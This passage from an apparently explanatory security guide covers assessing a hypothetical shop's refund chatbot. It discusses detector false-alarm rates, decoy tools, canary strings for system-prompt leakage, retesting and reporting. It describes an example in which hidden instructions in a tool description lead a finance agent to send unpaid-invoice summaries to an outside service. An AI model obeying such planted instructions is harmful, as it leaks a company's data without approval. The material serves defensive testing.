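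At Harrow Lane, those rates would produce about 45 true alarms and 1,200 false ones, so fewer than 4% of alarms would be right. In Corll's test, 81.5% were right, mainly because attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations, compared with 0.05% at the shop. Corll also built nearly all the attacks from known attack phrases. The method caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent wording, as most questions about refunds do.

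In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) made detection harder by pairing harmful conversations with harmless ones of the same length and topic. A simple score set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. A trained model flagged only 0.8% of the harmless ones, but it flagged 11.6% to 20% of ordinary chats from other sources. A variant of the model flagged none of those chats.

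Existing guardrail models were also inconsistent. Llama Guard 3 separated harmful synthetic conversations from harmless ones almost perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.695 on attacks written by people, where Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. Mishra and colleagues used no customer-service logs, so a shop would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own conversations before relying on any of these detectors.

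Even a good session-level detector misses someone who asks one question per chat. *Magnet* (2026) identifies this as a general gap, because defences that track a conversation discard the information they have gathered when it ends. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a filter for attempts to extract system prompts, which likewise depends on software that correctly groups messages from the same interaction.

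Refunds require orders, so a shop can link chat sessions better than most chatbot operators can. Its back end can match chats that involve the same order, customer account, delivery address or payment card. Repeated rejected refunds, or requests above and below a limit that get steadily closer to it, are stronger evidence of probing than the wording of any message. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also suggests looking for long runs of nearly identical messages and usage that keeps approaching a quota without exceeding it.

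When an alarm goes off, Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a request to clarify, then adding checks such as stronger authentication, and ending the session only if the risk persists. Harrow Lane could have staff check the flagged customer's next refund, which would cost $4 and which an honest customer would notice only as a delay. If every flagged customer then asked for a refund, these checks would cost $320 a month under the session rule and about $8,200 under the message filter.

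### Decoy tools and marker strings

Because probes are so rare, an alarm that almost never goes off falsely can be useful even if it misses most probes. Decoys can provide such an alarm. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a honeypot as a system with no real purpose, so any contact with it is suspicious, and a honeytoken as the same idea applied to data. Harrow Lane could put a fake discount code in the system prompt and have the checkout raise an alarm if anyone enters it.

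*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the idea to tools. The operator adds decoy functions to the model's tool list, which do nothing but have names that suggest administrator powers. No ordinary request should lead the model to call one, so the paper treats any call as an attack and claims "one hundred percent precision". It infers this from how the system should behave, but models sometimes call the wrong tool. If Harrow Lane's model called a decoy by mistake in one ordinary chat in 20,000, and 10% of probes triggered one, the shop would get five true alarms and five false ones a month.

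Most reconnaissance would not trigger a decoy tool, because asking what the assistant can do requires no tool call. The assistant might also mention the decoy to an honest customer who asks the same thing. The shop must add any decoy to the answer key, or it will wrongly score a tester who finds the decoy as having invented a tool.

The measurements of decoys come from other settings, mostly automated attacks on websites. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which placing decoy addresses beside a vulnerable one cut the attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19% without those clues.

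A random code in the system prompt, called a marker string or canary word, can also raise an alarm on the live site, like the one Harrow Lane can use to score its testers. Software searches each reply for the code before sending it to the customer. A reply without the code may still reveal part of the prompt, because the model may leave out the code, change its spelling, translate the text or paraphrase a rule.

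Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested such checks on a document chatbot they had built, using 11,000 messages that reliably extracted its system prompt. The default marker checks in two open-source products, Vigil and Rebuff, caught none of the leaks. A shop that uses a marker should therefore test it on the staging copy by making the assistant print its prompt and confirming that the alarm goes off.

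### When to test again

An assessment covers one combination of model, instructions and software. When one of these changes, the shop should repeat the tests that depend on it.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Every conversation test, including questions about refunds and discounts |
| The system prompt or the documents | Tests of stated restrictions, and a search of replies for staff-only text |
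| A tool, its settings or its description | Direct calls just below and above each limit, and the search of the page code |
| The chat window | The search of page code and traffic, and an attempt to alter the history on the staging copy |
| The order or payment software | Direct calls through every channel that can lead to a payment |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. In Microsoft's example, a company connects its finance agent to an outside service that checks invoices. A developer later hides instructions in the tool's description, while its name and visible summary stay the same. The agent then collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the service. In some configurations, a new description takes effect without anyone's approval, and Microsoft advises reviewing such changes as strictly as changes to the system prompt. Harrow Lane can keep a copy of each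 description and compare it with the current one every day.

Back-end refund limits are quick to retest. A $75 limit on single payments works if the software pays a $75 refund requested by a direct call but holds a $76 one until someone approves it. A second call on the same order tests the limit on the running total.

Restrictions that only the model enforces take many more attempts to test. If the assistant reveals nothing from the staff handbook in ten sessions, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 26% of sessions, at 95% confidence. After 100 sessions with no disclosure, the upper bound is 3%. The shop should also retest regularly, since a vendor may change the model without telling its customers.

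### What the assessment report must contain

The finished report has to let someone who took no part in the test understand each finding, repair it and check the repair. It needs:

- the written permission, the dates, the systems in scope and anything the testers left out;
- the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and back end they tested;
- the number of sessions behind each result, including those in which nothing happened;
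- recall and precision from the blind round, separately for tools, knowledge sources, restrictions and refund limits;
- every finding, with its evidence, its rating and the answers to the four questions behind the rating;
- for each restriction, whether it is stated or enforced, and in which channels;
- promises and refusals that contradicted the shop's policy or the customer's legal rights;
- any real customer data the testers saw, whom they told and when they deleted it;
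- for each repair, a named person, a deadline and the retest that will show it worked.

Harrow Lane's entry on the refund limit might read: "The stated limit is $75 per order, but the back end pays up to $200. On the staging copy, the assistant paid a $90 refund in 1 of 10 sessions. When called directly, the back end accepted $200 and rejected $201. The rating is high. The repair is to hold any refund above $75 for staff approval. To pass the retest, a direct call for $76 must wait for approval."

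The full report would be useful to a fraudster, so only the people making the repairs should receive the transcripts and exact limits. Managers can work from a version with the ratings, costs and deadlines. The shop should also keep the report out of any document store that the assistant can search.
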